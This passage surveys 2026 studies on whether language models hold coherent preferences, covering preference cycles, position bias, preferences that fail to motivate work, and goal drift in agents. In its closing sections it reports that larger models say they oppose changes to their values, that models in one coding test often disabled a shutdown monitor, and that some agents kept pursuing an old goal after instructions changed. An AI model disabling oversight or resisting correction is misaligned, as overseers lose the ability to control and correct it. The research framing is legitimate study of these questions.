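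As models got larger, the predictions improved and cycles became rarer. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

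This is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers, but weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model with a preferential gap between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". If it consistently favors one when forced to choose, it will look as if it has a preference.

The models also had nothing at stake, because the outcomes they chose between were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and had to answer one from each pair. More capable models tended to have lower rates of cycles (a correlation of −0.67).

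Some of this may come from several models' strong bias towards whichever option came in a particular position, which can produce cycles by itself. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with tasks from various occupations, leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit a model. But if weaker models produce cycles mainly because of position bias, part of the improvement in stronger models may come from losing that bias, not from having better-organised values.

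Most models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Most also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Developers have no obvious reason to train either preference, and they often reward models for doing tedious work. So a model's consistent preferences need not be the ones its developers wanted.

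### How the question changes the answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on six tests:

| Test | What a model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the options offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
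| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Choose a portfolio that is better on both return and risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Respond smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk | 1.000 for all |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

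The names "completeness" and "continuity" could mislead. A model can score 1 for completeness by always answering "A" or "B", even if it has preferential gaps, and the continuity test doesn't include tiny risks of disaster.

Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity, because the position of an option affected their choice between identical portfolios. The models lose no money by this when the portfolios are identical. But Buchanan and Foster combined the results from both orders to cancel out the effect of position before testing for cycles, so the high transitivity scores describe the corrected results. A broker who could decide the order of the offers would be dealing with the models' uncorrected choices, although Buchanan and Foster find that position matters only when two options are nearly equal in value.

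Larger models did no better with irrelevant alternatives. In four of the five same-family pairs among the 12 models, the larger model scored lower. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.301 and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.586. All 12 models were averse to risk, some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training could give a small model a risk attitude they chose, so a developer can change a model's preferences while leaving it consistent.

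The order of the options had larger effects on moral questions. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or the violation of something sacred. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's answers fitted a single ranking if they had to agree with it at least half the time. Only eight sets fitted one if the answers had to agree with it at least 90% of the time.

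In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed either the ranking or how the answers failed to form one. In one case, the wrong that a model had ranked worst of seven became the second least bad. These results come from the probabilities of the models' first words, before any reasoning, and the models might do better with time to think.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But these rankings didn't match any of the individual sets. A made-up example shows how averaging can hide a cycle:

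| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 60% |

In the original order, the model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but averaging its answers across orders produces a consistent ranking of the three. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers across orders and wordings, so averaging may explain some of the consistency they found. An average can still be a useful summary of a model, but an agent doing a task usually sees a choice in only one order and wording.

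### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain such inconsistencies. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking with the usual sort of noise, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time.

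The researchers tested seven models on four tasks: judging jokes, deciding whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations, and comparing isotope half-lives. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than a single noisy ranking could explain. This held even among answers to questions with the same wording and order. One model preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

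Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is more like a parliament than a single person. Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and each answer may draw on a different consistent ranking. If so, a model could have circular preferences for the same reason that a parliament voting by majority can. They found between one and almost five rankings, depending on the model and the task. For human respondents on the car dilemmas, they found about 2.6.

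This probably explains some of the inconsistency but not all of it. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found essentially one ranking. It also found several rankings for questions of fact, such as half-lives, where a model may give conflicting answers because it doesn't know the correct ones. Wasson and colleagues tested a similar idea on their moral questions, and only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of consistent rankings.

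### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a consistent ranking might not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving 1,000 people from a certain country, then fitted utilities in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the models' preferences were very coherent by the usual standard.

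The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task in two versions. The prize was an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the prizes, for a total of 8,400 pairs.

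A model that cared about these outcomes should have written better entries for the prizes it ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman compared the effect of the prizes with the effects of other changes to the instructions:

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
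| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-ranked prizes made no detectable difference, and they had no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do well helped in 25 of the combinations, so the models were capable of better work and the judges could recognise it.

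Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too similar. Prizes further apart in a model's ranking had no larger effect, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

Passing up an easy way to get what they wanted doesn't necessarily make the models means-end incoherent, because means-end coherence concerns what an agent intends, not what it prefers. A model that ranks pandas above parrots may never have intended to save pandas. It may also not believe that the sponsor exists or that a better essay would affect who wins, and if it lacks either belief, it violates no requirement. The result for harmful prizes suggests that the models paid some attention to the prize, although they could have been reacting to harmful words as they were trained to.

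Other studies show that models' preferences sometimes carry over to their behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman themselves tested only writing, and couldn't afford to test the most advanced models. Their experiment shows that a model can have a consistent ranking without being motivated by it, but leaves open whether some models are sometimes motivated by what they prefer.

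### What models report and how they choose

We can also look for the goal that would best explain a model's decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each had a certain illness. They separately asked the models to diagnose each patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They then calculated how much weight each model implicitly gave to avoiding a missed illness compared with avoiding a false alarm.

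Suppose missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a model can't defer, it should diagnose a patient as ill whenever the chance of illness is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm of either diagnosis is the same (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9). If it diagnoses one patient as ill at 8% and another as healthy at 30%, no single ratio between the two harms can explain both decisions.

The models were fairly but not perfectly consistent by this test. All of them had trouble describing the costs that best explained their choices and adopting different costs when told to. So asking a model about its goals may be a poor way to predict what it will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that assuming models had their intended preferences made predictions of their choices less accurate. The most accurate predictions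 came from estimating both what each model preferred and how imperfectly it acted on those preferences.

### Mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something different. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and looked at whether the models made the same mistake each time. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

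Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. If it always gives the same wrong answer, its incoherence is 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their mistakes were, even across different attempts at the same problem. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

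Their measure can rise while a model becomes less erratic, as these invented figures show:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The large model's answers vary less, but its incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen even more. The measure is also weak evidence about preferences. A freight agent that always wants to deliver by Friday could misread a timetable one week and forget a customs form the next. Its mistakes would vary even though it had the same goal throughout. These results are therefore compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, but suggest that a long task gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes, even if its goal stays the same.

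### Keeping a goal through a long task

Studies of "goal drift" test whether a model keeps pursuing the goal it was given. The 2025 *Technical Report* on goal drift found that every agent in the study drifted to some extent during long tasks when the situation pressured it to do something else.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. An agent managed an imaginary investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from other people urged it to care about the environment. Drift was roughly the share of the fund's money in stocks that didn't serve the agent's assigned goal. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models or model versions hardly did.

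The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but some still failed. Even a model that resists direct pressure may therefore follow a bad example in its own records.

Some of these failures look like means-end incoherence. In another test, the agents had to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to pursuing profit. Several recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks they already owned, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget. They seemed to have the new goal and know how to pursue it, but didn't fully do so. But clearer instructions helped some models in a related test, so a few of these agents may just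 have misunderstood their instructions.

A model can keep a goal without trying to protect it. Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instructions midway through a task, changing the goal from maximising profit to reducing emissions. Two models usually went on maximising profit. They may have been holding on to the old goal, or they may not have noticed the change. One of the two was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that didn't reason before acting, and the version that did reason usually switched to the new goal.

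Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes and found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. We would expect this from Omohundro's argument, but the finding is about the models' answers, and the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Experimenters have seen models act in goal-directed and unwanted ways in some situations, and in Hudson's coding test, models often disabled a monitor that could shut them down. But the monitor threatened a task they had been given, so we can't tell from the test whether they would protect their goals for the goals' own sake.

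### Whether capability brings coherence

The clearest evidence that it does comes from comparing models with and without the ability to reason before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that models of different families and sizes satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity more often when they could reason.

But the same study shows that a prompt can easily change a model's preferences. When the researchers told a small reasoning model to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Emotional prompts made its preferences only slightly less consistent, so they remained fairly coherent even when they changed. Even without such prompts, the model strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. Elga and Gustafsson argue that this preference would expose an agent to a money pump.

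*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such preferences may belong to the character a model is playing. The researchers found a signal in models' internal activity that predicted which tasks the models would choose. Strengthening this signal while a model played an evil character made the model more evil, so what the signal favours seems to depend on the character. If so, a developer who wants to know what an AI agent will pursue would need to know which character it will be playing and how easily a user could change that character.

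Training data may explain much of the consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have preferences more similar to each other's, and suggest that this is because they learn from much of the same text. A model that has learned what people usually value more could answer consistently without having goals of its own. How consistent a model's values look can also depend on how researchers ask about them, according to earlier work cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026).

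These results don't support the coherence argument's explanation that agents become consistent because inconsistency leaves them worse off. A model loses nothing by having circular preferences among parrots, kayaks and paintings, yet larger models have fewer such cycles. Their consistency more likely comes from a better grasp of the questions and of the text they learned from. Training that rewards success in long tasks could still produce the kind of pressure Omohundro described, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

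These experiments also don't show whether a model could be exploited. Buchanan and Foster, for example, asked every question in a fresh session, so the model couldn't remember its earlier choices. EJT's policy for avoiding losses requires that memory. To test whether a model would lose money, someone would have to offer it a series of trades in a single session, let it remember them, and check what it had left at the end.
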